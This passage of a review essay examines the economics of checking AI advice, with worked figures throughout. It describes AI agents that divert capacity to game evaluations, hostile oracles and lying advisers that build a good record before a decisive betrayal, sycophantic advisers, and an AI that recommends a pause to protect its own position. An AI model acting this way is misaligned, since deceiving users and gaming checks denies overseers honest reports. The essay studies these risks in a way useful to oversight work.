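*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) starts from the habits of individual users. Some reconstruct the AI system's reasoning and accept only what they can justify themselves. Others work with the system over several drafts, audit its output before using it, or check only when the stakes are high. Those who check least accept answers by default, which the paper calls "instrumental delegation". People switch between these habits depending on how competent the system seems, which errors they notice and how burdensome checking feels.

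Errors that nobody notices do not change anyone's habits. A person who audits every answer finds mistakes and so has a reason to keep auditing, while a person who delegates everything finds few, even if the system makes just as many, and has little reason to change. Careless use can therefore become stable without anyone deciding that the errors are worth tolerating.

Hila then treats the choice between responsible use and delegation as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs ranked in the same order as in the previous section's two-firm example. The paper assumes this order instead of deriving it, so it does not show that ordinary AI use has this structure. Its point about scale is more useful. When millions of people draw on the same pool of documents and code, each person who checks puts in all the effort of checking but adds almost nothing to the pool's reliability.

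The paper also describes "delegation lock-in", in which careful users stop checking because they cannot keep pace with a majority that delegates. This can be a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose unchecked work is worth 10 to a user when nobody else relies on it, but only 6 when everybody does, because errors have spread through the shared material. Checked work is worth 8 after subtracting the effort of checking, and using the same method as everyone else adds 3. If everyone delegates, each user gets 9, and one who starts checking alone gets 8. If everyone checks, each gets 11, and one who starts delegating alone gets 10. Either habit can therefore persist once everyone has adopted it, though all users are better off when everyone checks.

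Whether talking helps depends on which kind of problem the group faces. In the lock-in example, once a group agrees to check, each member does better by keeping the agreement as long as the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone has a reason to promise to check and then not do it. Hila is still hopeful about open discussion, reasoning that people who argue for a norm in front of others feel bound by it. That seems plausible for a small team that works together every day, but much less so for competing firms that never see each other's work.

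Indirect signals can make matters worse. A worker who sees colleagues produce twice as much with AI learns the benefit of delegating, but not how many errors they let through. A colleague who claims not to use AI may be hiding it because the group disapproves. Hila expects a lasting minority of careful users to stop some groups from moving to full delegation.

Institutions can change the payoffs through disclosure rules, audits and penalties. In the two-firm example, an expected penalty above 15.5 for skipping the check would make checking the better choice whatever the rival did. If auditors caught only one skipped check in ten, the fine would have to exceed 155. Auditors would also have to distinguish a real check from a form signed without checking, which is difficult when the advice turned out to be right.

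### Why more verification may not help

Pinter (2026) takes account of wages and prices in such a market in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper. The result is less obvious than the conclusion one might expect, that firms buy too little verification.

Each firm in the model owns AI capacity and hands control of it to an AI agent. The agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the real problem, that raises a score the owner does not care about. The agent values both its owner's profit and the score. The owner knows this but cannot dictate how the agent uses the capacity. As the agents together divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely.

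Falling wages partly limit how much the agents divert. When agents divert more, people have a smaller supply of useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents give some weight to profit, they divert less than they otherwise would. The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect, because it lowers the profit that firms expect to keep but not the agents' scores, which makes useful work less attractive to the agents.

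These forces can produce more than one outcome in the same economy. In one of Pinter's examples, the agents may end up diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. His risk formula puts the chance of a common loss at roughly 14% in the best case and nearly 99% in the worst. He chose the figures in this example to show that several outcomes are possible. When he asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. That exercise makes the assumptions explicit, but it is not a measurement.

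Pinter then lets owners pay for verification that weakens their agents' incentive to divert. If every firm buys more of it and keeps the same AI capacity, more AI does useful work, firms want more workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which brings back some of the diversion. Since the firms have also paid for the extra verification, people may not be better off. Owners therefore do not necessarily buy too little verification for the AI capacity they have.

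Firms can reduce the risk of a common loss without producing less if they coordinate a small shift of spending from AI capacity to verification. In an invented example, firms own 100 units of capacity and their agents divert 20, which leaves 80 for useful work. If the firms cut capacity to 90 and spend the savings on verification that reduces diversion to 10, they still have 80 useful units, with half the diversion and a lower risk of a common loss. The shift needs coordination because the lower risk benefits everyone, including firms that keep buying capacity.

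Verification in this model means controlling what an agent does with its resources, which is broader than checking one piece of advice. The two overlap when an agent spends effort on making an answer look right. In both cases, a rule requiring more checks may achieve less than expected if firms keep expanding their use of AI at the same time.

### One hundred firms, one mistake

The common loss in Pinter's model can come from a shared service. If several firms rely on the same software and one agent disrupts it, all of them may lose income. He cites a study by Tully and co-authors that detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals immediately after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. The case shows how far a single fault can spread through a shared supplier, although the update was not AI advice.

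AI advice can spread a mistake in the same way even when no system breaks down. Suppose 100 firms each act on advice that is wrong 5% of the time. If they use unrelated sources, their errors are independent, but if they all get the same answer from one system, any error affects all of them at once.

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that are wrong | 5 | 5 |
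| Chance that no firm is wrong | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that 10 or more are wrong | 2.8% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | practically zero | 5% |

Each firm has a 5% chance of being wrong whether the firms share a system or err independently, so the expected number of wrong firms is the same. If total damage is proportional to the number of wrong firms, sharing a system does not raise the expected loss. Sharing raises it when each failure makes the others worse, as when firms all try to sell the same asset at once or when patients from many hospitals need the few that still function. If damage grows with the square of the number of wrong firms, the expected damage is about 30 with independent errors and 500 with a shared system. No firm has much reason to pay for a different system to prevent this, because its own chance of being wrong would still be 5%.

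Real systems fall between these extremes, but even a modest overlap matters. If firms' errors are independent, the number of wrong firms typically varies by about 2 around the average of 5. If the correlation between any two firms' errors is 0.2, the number typically varies by about 10.

When firms share an error, a single check can protect all of them. Using the figures from the two-firm example, a check saves one firm 18 on average, so publishing the result would save 100 firms 1,800 in total. If the check costs 50, it is well worth buying for the group, but a firm that paid for it alone would lose money on average, so each may wait for another to pay.

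### Using AI to check AI

Using AI to check AI output gets cheaper as computing costs fall, but Catalini and colleagues argue that it creates false confidence. In their model, AI systems drift away from what people want in proportion to the gap between the tasks AI can perform and the tasks people can verify. An AI checker appears to close this gap, but if it has the same blind spots as the system it checks, it approves the same mistakes. The model represents this by multiplying the rate of drift by a large penalty.

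They assume the size of this penalty and do not estimate it. Their equation is also not enough to support their conclusion. If AI checking closes the gap completely, drift is zero however large the penalty is, because the equation multiplies the penalty by the gap. If checking cuts the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, drift gets worse only when the penalty is larger than 4. The argument holds in general only if drift depends on the gap that remains when only sound checks count.

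Whether an AI check does harm depends largely on what it replaces. Suppose advice is wrong 5% of the time, and shared blind spots make an AI checker miss half of the errors. If nobody checked the advice before, adding the AI checker reduces wrong answers from 5% to 2.5%. If the AI checker replaces a person who missed only a tenth of the errors, wrong answers rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. Users who believe the AI checker is as good as that person are overconfident in both cases, but the AI checker increases wrong answers only in the second.

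False confidence can also do harm by encouraging people to use more advice. A firm that acts on 1,000 answers makes 50 mistakes without the AI checker and 25 with it. If the firm feels safer with the checker and so acts on 3,000 answers, it makes 75 mistakes. Whether it is worse off depends on how much it gains from the extra 2,000 decisions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues' findings on shared errors and Song's on review by a second model, both described earlier, suggest that the concern is real but the outcome varies. Neither study gives a value for the penalty. The argument is weakest where a machine checks against something independent of the model, as when a program tests each step of a formal proof. Catalini and colleagues themselves count mathematical proofs and protein structures among the cases where people can use AI safely because checking the result is much easier than understanding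 how the system found it. An AI assistant that looks up citations in a court register is closer to these cases than one that rereads a brief and judges whether it sounds right.

### Buyers who hold back

Buyers may refuse a product they know they can't check. High verification costs would then slow the adoption of AI instead of filling the market with unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues offer some support for this view, observing that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also argues that many companies hesitate to build AI into their work because they fear unpredictable losses and legal liability.

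Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, make a related but narrower argument about where responsibility lies. AI tools make it easy for a company to buy a task from an outside supplier. But if the output is expensive to verify, or the company cannot pass on responsibility for it, they expect the company to keep the evidence, review and sign-off under its own control. For example, a company might buy in document extraction but keep audit sign-off in-house. Expensive verification can therefore lead a company that uses AI to tighten its control over review, whereas in the runaway risk zone it leads to no review.

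A firm is likely to use AI advice without checking it when a check costs more than the advice saves and the expected loss from mistakes is less than the saving. Suppose AI advice saves a firm 30 per case compared with paying a person, the advice is wrong 5% of the time, and a check costs 35. The firm never buys the check, because it costs more than the saving. Using unchecked advice is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than 600, since 5% of 600 equals the saving of 30. If a mistake costs 400, the firm gains 10 per case on average and uses the advice. If a mistake costs 1,000, it would lose 20 per case on average, so it keeps the person.

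If the check costs 5 and catches 90% of errors, the firm uses the advice and checks it in both cases. A high verification cost can therefore lead firms either to use advice without checking it or not to use it at all, depending on how much of the loss falls on the buyer.

This reasoning assumes that buyers know the error rate. A firm that believes the advice is wrong only 2% of the time will use it unchecked even when a mistake costs 1,400, but would not do so if it knew the true rate was 5%. Economists have long argued that rational buyers assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing, which pushes good sellers to disclose. Hila doubts that this protects AI users, because sellers can win customers with fluent, confident answers instead of evidence.

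Review inside the company can also fail. Hydari and Muzaffar warn of "rule debt", which builds up when employees put decision rules, such as when to escalate an insurance claim, into instructions for AI agents. These instructions may have no owner, no record of changes and no tests. The company remains responsible for the decisions but may no longer know which rules produced them.

### Liability, insurance and staged adoption

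Liability makes a firm pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, this raises the verification budget B and moves tasks from the runaway risk zone into the safe one. The effect can be large because firms also benefit from one another's checks, which set precedents and produce shared tools. In a simple version of their formula, where the cost of checking rises with the square of the effort, a firm that bears a fifth of the harm it causes makes only a fifth of the effort that would be best for society.

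More liability does not always lead to more checking. Suppose a mistake in the example above does 1,000 of harm, of which the firm bears 400 and its clients 600. The firm gains 10 by using the advice unchecked, while its clients expect to lose 30. If the firm has to pay for all the harm, it stops using the advice and pays a person instead, because a check at 35 is still too expensive. That is better than the original outcome, but a cheaper check would be better still. If a check cost 5, the firm would be 20 better off using checked advice than paying a person, even with full liability.

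Liability also depends on victims being able to trace the harm to the advice, the harm appearing before the firm closes, and the firm being able to pay. These conditions are hardest to meet where the damage is delayed or spread thinly over many people, and Catalini and colleagues expect verification budgets to collapse in those areas. Stronger liability may also increase the cost of each check by making firms compete for scarce experts and raising their wages. Catalini and colleagues expect these experts to concentrate in a few large firms that can afford to guarantee results.

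Insurance turns a rare large loss into a regular premium. Yuan and colleagues simulated 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model making each firm's decisions. By the end, 84.38% of firms had adopted AI when insurance was available, compared with 74.97% when it was not, and the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. The comparison rests on three pairs of runs. It supports the idea that fear of large losses can hold adoption back. However, the simulation held moral hazard constant, so it cannot show whether firms take less care once insured, for example by checking less.

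Whether an insured firm still has a financial reason to check AI advice depends on the terms of its policy. If a mistake costs 400 and happens 5% of the time, full cover costs the insurer 20 on average. A firm that pays a premium of 20 whether or not it checks saves nothing by checking. If a check catches 90% of errors, the insurer's expected cost falls to 2, so it could charge firms that check 18 less, which would give them the same incentive they had without insurance. The insurer can only do this if it can observe the checks, so Catalini and colleagues call for standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit. Insurance cannot replace liability, because an insurer has no reason to care about harm for which its client is not liable.

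Correlated error is a more serious obstacle. An insurer that covers the 100 firms in the earlier example at 20 each collects 2,000. If their errors are independent, it has only a 2.8% chance of having to pay ten or more claims, which would total at least 4,000. If the firms all err together, it has a 5% chance of owing 40,000, or 20 times what it collected. The insurer would then need far more capital or have to limit how many of its clients used the same system.

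Staged adoption means letting a few users rely on a system before the rest. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* is the best-known economic treatment, and Pinter places it among studies that weigh the benefits of a technology against its risks to society. The model of Catalini and colleagues includes a version of the idea, a cap on the amount of AI work that rises as verification improves:

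N ≤ X_max/((1 − τ)·(1 − v)),

where X_max is the most hidden harm that society will accept. If that limit is 5, τ is 0.9 and people can verify half of the work, the cap is 100 units. If they learn to verify three quarters of it, the cap rises to 200. A regulator who wanted to apply this rule would have to measure τ and v, and the reason for the cap is that much of the work is hard to judge.

Staging is most useful against shared errors. If five of the 100 firms act on the advice and the other 95 wait to see the results, the expected loss from a shared error falls from 2,000 to 100, but the 95 firms are late whenever the advice is good. On these figures, staging is worthwhile if each of them loses less than about 21 by being late. With independent errors, the five firms' results would show roughly how often the system fails but not which of the other firms had received bad advice.

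A limit on one industry can also affect others. In Pinter's example with two sectors, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare when it falls on one sector and lowers it when it falls on the other, because the price change alters how agents behave in both. A staged rollout also has to last long enough for errors to appear, and the early group has to resemble the firms that follow. If the first five firms check every answer by hand because they know the regulator is watching, the other 95 will learn very little from their good results about using the advice unchecked.

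## Arguments about advisers more capable than their users

The models so far assume that a firm can check advice if it spends enough money and time. That may stop being true when the adviser is much more capable than the user. A beginner who receives a grandmaster's move can study the board all day and still not know whether it is good. The share of errors that a check catches, d in the earlier condition for checking, would then be close to zero, and checking would not be worthwhile even with no rival and no deadline.

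The user can still choose between following the advice and relying on their own judgement. Let q be the probability that the advice is good, G what good advice gains over the user's own choice, and H what bad advice loses. Following it pays when

q > H/(G + H).

If good advice brings a gain (G) of 100 and bad advice does harm (H) of 400, following the advice is worthwhile on average only if it is good more than 80% of the time. If H is 10,000, it has to be good about 99% of the time. Studying the advice won't reveal the probability that it is good (q), so the user has to estimate q from other evidence.

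### A track record in place of a check

People usually take the estimate from the adviser's past, which leads to the track-record argument:

1. The adviser has nearly always been right when people could find out.
2. An adviser that has nearly always been right will probably be right again.
3. Checking its next answer would take too long, or more skill than anyone has.

Therefore, people should act on the next answer without checking it.

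*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses an AI system called Agent-3 for its research. People need several days to double-check what the system does in one. Agent-3 also begins to advise on strategy, such as how to allocate resources and deal with the government. The staff are sceptical at first, but become less so as the system "gradually builds up a strong track record on short-term decisions". The forecast draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but nobody has observed a company with an adviser like Agent-3.

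The same story contains a serious objection. Training has made Agent-3 honest only where the trainers could tell honest answers from dishonest ones, as in well-defined machine-learning tasks, and its good record comes from tasks of that kind. When asked about politics, it repeats the median view of news sources and educated elites, or agrees with the user if it knows the user's opinion.

A longer record of the same kind would not help, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an adviser is right 99% of the time on everything, and a 20% chance that it is right 99% of the time where people can check its answers but only half the time elsewhere. Both kinds of adviser would produce the same record. Whether that record contains ten correct answers or ten thousand, the user should keep the same probabilities and expect about 89% of the uncheckable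 answers to be right. That accuracy is good enough if H is 400 but not if H is 10,000.

Even when new questions resemble the old ones, users need a very long record of correct answers before they can rely on an adviser for rare, grave decisions. An adviser that has answered 300 questions without a mistake probably has an error rate below 1%. If bad advice would do a thousand times as much harm as good advice does good, the user needs an error rate below 0.1%. To be similarly confident of that, the user would have to see about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

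A user can limit the damage by starting small. A company that lets an AI system manage 1% of its budget can lose at most that 1%, whether or not the system is honest. Trusting the system with the other 99% based on good results is much riskier, because a dishonest adviser may behave well until the stakes are high.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show when a trial can reveal whether an adviser more capable than its user is hostile. A player opens two of many doors, one after the other. One door hides a great prize and another a small one. Before each choice, an oracle (an AI system that can only exchange messages) suggests a door. It knows what is behind every door, and it wants the player either to win or to lose. A friendly oracle suggests the door with the great prize first, but a hostile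 one does not, because the player would win the great prize and the oracle could then deny them only the small one. A player who finds the great prize by following the first suggestion can therefore trust the second.

Miller and colleagues then add a trap that goes off only if the player opens its door second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle now has reason to give away the prize to win the player's trust, so the player learns nothing about the oracle's honesty from receiving it. A good record is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest adviser would have had to give up too much to earn it. To build a record of success on short-term decisions, like Agent-3's, a dishonest adviser would give up little compared with what it could gain from one decision that nobody can reverse.

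Concern for its reputation can keep an adviser careful if the adviser has future business to lose. Forethought, a research organisation, imagines tools that would show anyone's track record in a few clicks. It also warns that early, imperfect systems may keep their users' trust after better ones appear, and that people may adopt systems that are not reliably accurate without being able to tell. Reputation also depends on outcomes eventually becoming clear, which may never happen with advice on long-term strategy.

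### Playing chess with an adviser that may lie

Someone who doubts an adviser's record can still try to judge each piece of advice, or set advisers against each other. Miller and colleagues proposed measuring how well this works in chess, where computers already play far better than people. A player would get advice from either a friendly oracle or a hostile one, knowing the odds of each but not which it was. Hostile oracles would be common enough that always ignoring the advice was better than always following it. The experiment would test whether a clever player could do better than always ignoring it.

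In the proposal, machine learning would train the player, both oracles and the opponent. The player would pick a move before seeing the advice, then either keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested, which would show whether the advice influenced the player. Miller and colleagues wanted to know how high the probability that an oracle was friendly had to be before the player began to use its advice. A threshold of 40% would be less encouraging than one of 20% for people who hope to use untrusted AI.

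Distrust would change the behaviour of both oracles. The hostile one could not keep suggesting blunders, because the player would stop listening. It would have to give decent advice and steer towards positions where a losing move looks good. A suspicious user may also get worse advice from an honest adviser, since the friendly oracle might have to pass over the best move because it looked strange and suggest a weaker one that the player could understand.

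Miller and colleagues published a plan without results. Hobbyists later played some similar games with people in place of the oracles, prompted by a separate suggestion from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports one in which a weak player had three stronger advisers, one honest and two lying. The player was rated roughly 800–900, the advisers about 1500–1600, and the computer opponent an estimated 1200–1300. The player won in about two and a half hours, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

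The player had won by judging the moves instead of the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones. This supports the objection that answers are often easier to check than to find, but only weakly, because the computer made simple mistakes and the liars spent much of the game giving good advice to gain trust. One liar invented a danger to the player's queen to talk him out of a move the honest adviser favoured, but the danger turned out to be real and the lie may have saved the game.

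A second game had a wider gap in skill and a worse result. The player was new to chess, and his three advisers were rated about 1900. Late in the game, one of the two liars suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was running out and the player took the rook at once. He lost, and afterwards said he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying. The organiser mainly blamed the lack of time, though the player had also struggled with chess notation.

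*AI debate*, an online exercise from the same month as the first game, let readers question a truthful and a deceptive "AI", both played by the organiser. One reader questioned both at length, then followed the deceptive one with 75% confidence. A chess engine rated the honest suggestion at +2 for the reader's side, the deceptive one at −2, and two moves the reader had thought of independently at 0, so the advice left the reader worse off than no advice. In another position, where readers saw a written debate without questioning the advisers, all three who named their move chose the weaker one, although the two moves were close in strength. One had first sided with the truthful adviser but grew suspicious when it defended its move with a sequence too long to follow.

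A couple of games and a handful of readers are too few to establish how often people would detect a lying adviser, and none of the liars was an AI system. The results do show a weakness in relying on rival advisers to expose each other's errors. At least one adviser must be honest on the point at issue, and the user must be able to follow the argument that settles it. Otherwise the more persuasive side wins. If the rivals are AI systems, they may also make the same mistakes, as described earlier.

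When advice is easy to check, the adviser does not have to be honest. Miller and colleagues give the example of a player who chooses the inputs to a mathematical function and earns its output. If the player can easily compute the output, a hostile oracle can only waste a little time. The same holds for the machine-checked proofs mentioned earlier. A bridge design is more dangerous, because the oracle can look for a flaw that the player's tests will miss. The protection depends on whether the check covers everything that matters.

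### Selection for people who defer

So far the user has been free to refuse advice that seems too risky. According to the selection argument, careful users may lose their influence even if none of them changes their mind:

1. People and firms that act on good AI advice at once gain more than those that wait to check it.
2. Money and influence determine who makes later decisions.

Therefore, decisions pass to those who defer to AI.

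Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI systems, because the AI systems would make faster and better decisions about investment and supply. Decision-makers elsewhere would face similar pressure to reduce human involvement, and "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The argument applies even if the AI adviser is honest, and it is strongest if the advice is good.

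Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the process might be hard to reverse. Firms that expect AI to take over a task have less reason to train people in it, so fewer people could judge the advice later. Companies that grow rich through AI could use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which would make a shared rule requiring checks less likely.

Critch tells a more extreme version in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, in which automated companies supply one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Humanity eventually dies out, although no single person or machine causes it. The companies are driven by "competitive pressure to produce", which Critch regards as a process that continues whoever fills each role. Replacing one reckless manager with a careful one would change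 little, because another company would take over the work.

These arguments concern what could happen, and much depends on how quickly deferring to AI advisers brings an advantage. In an invented example, firms that defer start with 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while careful firms grow by 5%. The firms that defer hold more than half of the market after 17 years. If they grew by only 10% a year, reaching that share would take them 48 years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the advantage of deferring might stop growing too.

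Bad advice can also reverse the selection. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the firms that defer all make the same mistake and lose 95% of what they have. Their long-run growth then falls to about 2.4% a year, less than half that of the careful firms. But the mistake has a 42% chance of not happening in the first 17 years, and by then the firms that defer would own most of the market. Selection favors whatever has worked so far, so it does little to protect against rare disasters.

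People also need not lose out when decisions pass to those who defer to AI. A company whose AI system serves its owners could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as they do, and its owners could spend the proceeds as they liked. This argument depends on the system being honest and on people owning enough of the companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part with a milder scenario, in which people keep considerable wealth but have less and less say in what the economy does.

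An adviser capable enough to help its user win such a race might also advise against racing. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* argues that trustworthy AI advisers would recognise uncontrolled, accelerating AI development as dangerous and warn decision-makers, who could then coordinate in response. This is the most hopeful of the objections, but it depends entirely on the advisers being honest. Developers could train such concerns out of their systems, and a sycophantic adviser would tell an ambitious client to go ahead.

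Honest advisers would not be enough to slow the race either. In the earlier example of two firms, skipping the check was better for each firm whatever its rival did, so an honest adviser serving only one of them would have to recommend skipping it. To slow the race, the advisers would have to help both firms reach an agreement that each could trust the other to keep. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* recognises a similar danger, in which some groups listen to cautious systems while others race ahead. It compares its ideal adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient but also has duties to public health.

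The essay cites David Mannheim's point that an AI system that helps to build its successor is working on its own replacement. If the system recommended a pause, a user who couldn't judge its reasons would have trouble telling whether it was right about the danger or protecting its own position. A pause is usually easier to reverse than a deployment, however, so wrongly pausing may do less harm than wrongly deploying.

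### Urgency

The urgency argument applies even to someone with no rivals:

1. A problem is killing people every day.
2. The AI system's advice would probably solve it.
3. People will go on dying while others check the advice.

Therefore, people should act on the advice now.

The argument is right that waiting harms people. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a day, an AI system proposes a treatment that has a 95% chance of stopping the deaths, and a proper check takes 90 days. Waiting causes 85,500 additional deaths on average. If the check catches 90% of bad treatments, it prevents more deaths than it causes only if a bad treatment would kill more than 1.9 million people. The case for acting at once is stronger when people can learn less by checking. If the treatment is so hard to understand that the check catches only 10% of bad treatments, the threshold rises to about 17 million deaths.

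However, if the 95% comes from the system's record on easier problems, the urgency argument has the same weakness as the track-record argument. Urgency makes a correct answer more valuable, but it doesn't make the system more likely to give one.

Miller and colleagues describe a case where following doubtful advice makes sense. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position would probably obey an oracle even if it was more likely to be hostile than friendly. For example, the player might have a 2% chance of winning alone, 50% with a friendly oracle's help and none with a hostile one's. If there is a 30% chance that the oracle is friendly, obeying it raises the chance of winning from 2% to 15%. In a level position, where the chances might be 50% alone, 90% with a friendly oracle and 5% with a hostile one, obeying the same oracle would lower the chance from 50% to about 31%.

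The desperate chess player is right to obey because a lost game cannot get any worse, and a patient whom no existing treatment can save is in a similar position. Few real emergencies are like this. A country with a deadly epidemic, for example, still has nearly all of its people to lose. Miller and colleagues suggest a version of the board game go in which the player tries to maximise the final score instead of just winning. The score could always get much worse, so blind obedience would almost never make sense. A government deciding for everyone resembles this go player.

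A short trial is often an option between acting at once and waiting for a full check. Giving the treatment to 1,000 volunteers for five days would mean about 4,750 deaths from delay instead of 85,500, and would put only those volunteers at risk. The trial would reveal fast-acting harm whatever the adviser's motives, but would miss harm that took months to appear. It also would not contain something that spreads by itself. Miller and colleagues imagine a hostile oracle that persuades someone who wants to design a beneficial organism to design a deadly virus instead, and such a virus would spread beyond a small release.

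## Experiments on checking AI advice under time pressure and incentives

Several experiments have given people the same kind of AI advice and changed only the time limit, the pay or the audience. Most measured whether people followed the advice rather than whether they checked it. Participants seldom had an independent source to consult, so the closest they could come to a check was to work out the answer themselves.

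### A ten-second countdown

Before a laboratory runs certain genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates by eye what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made this estimate for 20 images. Just over half of them had more than 15 years' experience. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and often far off for the rest.

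The researchers measured reliance by how far an expert's second estimate had moved from the first towards the AI's. If an expert first said 20%, the AI said 40% and the expert then said 30%, the weight on the AI was 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the increase of roughly 0.01 to 0.11. When an expert and the AI disagree by 20 points, an extra weight of 0.06 moves the second estimate 1.2 points closer to the AI's.

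With the AI's help, the experts missed the true value by 11.7 points on average without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points (one-tailed p = 0.045). The AI may therefore have reduced the effect of the countdown, but a direct test of this was not significant (p = 0.46).

Rosbach and colleagues also looked at a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one method of DNA sequencing requires. Experts who had been on the correct side of the threshold crossed to the wrong side after a mistaken AI estimate in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) with the countdown, and in the same number without it. These are shares of all decisions, including those where the AI was right, so the risk must be higher when the expert is right and the AI is wrong. Across both conditions, experts crossed to the wrong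 side 38 times and to the right side with the AI's help only 29 times. An AI system that improves the average estimate can therefore still do harm near a decision threshold.

The 19 harmful crossings under the countdown ended an average of 27.8 points from the truth, compared with 19.4 points for the 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the errors varied so much from case to case that an 8-point gap between two groups of 19 is weak evidence. The small average increase in reliance also could not explain so large a gap unless these cases were very unusual.

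The reliance measure may also overstate the countdown's effect. Experts' first estimates were less accurate when hurried. When a first estimate is erratic, the second is likely to lie further from it even if the expert trusts the AI no more than before, and the measure counts some of that distance as reliance. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists normally feel pressed by the number of samples waiting, not by a countdown on each one.

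### Which answer comes first

Time pressure can make people follow AI advice more or less, depending on when they see the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews three earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction of a student's performance at the start, and those with more time were more likely to adjust far enough away from a wrong prediction. Cao and colleagues gave the advice only after people had made their own decision, and extra time made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. In both experiments, people who were short of time tended to keep the answer they had first. The pathologists fit this pattern, because they saw the AI's estimate while forming their own and had given their earlier answers two weeks before.

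Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared showing AI advice before and after people made an initial decision, using a task of choosing medicines. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster, with similar accuracy. This supports showing the advice first when speed matters, though less strongly if the AI's errors are rare but serious, because average accuracy is a poor measure of how people respond to wrong advice. None of the participants in these three experiments were experts in the task.

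Mastrianni and colleagues tested experts in a situation closer to an emergency. In 12 simulated cases, 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff had limited time to decide whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They worked without AI, with an AI summary of the patient's condition, or with the summary and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and sometimes made its recommendations wrong. Participants were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than without help, and neither form of help slowed them down. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but their results with it did not differ significantly from their results with both, so the gain may not have come from the recommendation itself.

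That experiment shows that advice doctors have no time to verify can still improve their decisions. Because all the participants were under time pressure, it cannot show whether time pressure changes how doctors use advice. The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, and some used it to test their own reasoning. Others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

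A much larger study of non-experts found that they relied heavily on wrong AI answers even without a deadline. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles, many of them with access to an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly made right on some questions and wrong on others. Without added pressure, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. In a second experiment, which added time pressure, correct advice made up for some of the accuracy lost to the pressure. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy, as it had without the pressure, so errors made under time pressure are not necessarily caused by it.

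### Money for correct answers

If people follow wrong advice because they don't care enough about the answer, paying them for accuracy should help. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, with five experiments on 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model nearly always got wrong.

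Two of the experiments did not pay participants for accuracy. Participants without AI declined 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other, compared with 6% and 3% when participants could ask the AI. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. In one, participants read the payment rule once at the start and also rated their confidence. Another repeated the rule at every question, and the last also showed the AI's answer whether or not participants asked for it.

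| Average share of questions | AI, no money | AI, money | No AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, rule stated once | 1% | 2% | 21% |
| Declined, rule repeated | 2% | 8% | 41% |
| Declined, AI answer always shown | 1% | 7% | 39% |
| Correct, rule stated once | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Correct, rule repeated | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Correct, AI answer always shown | 7% | 14% | 27% |

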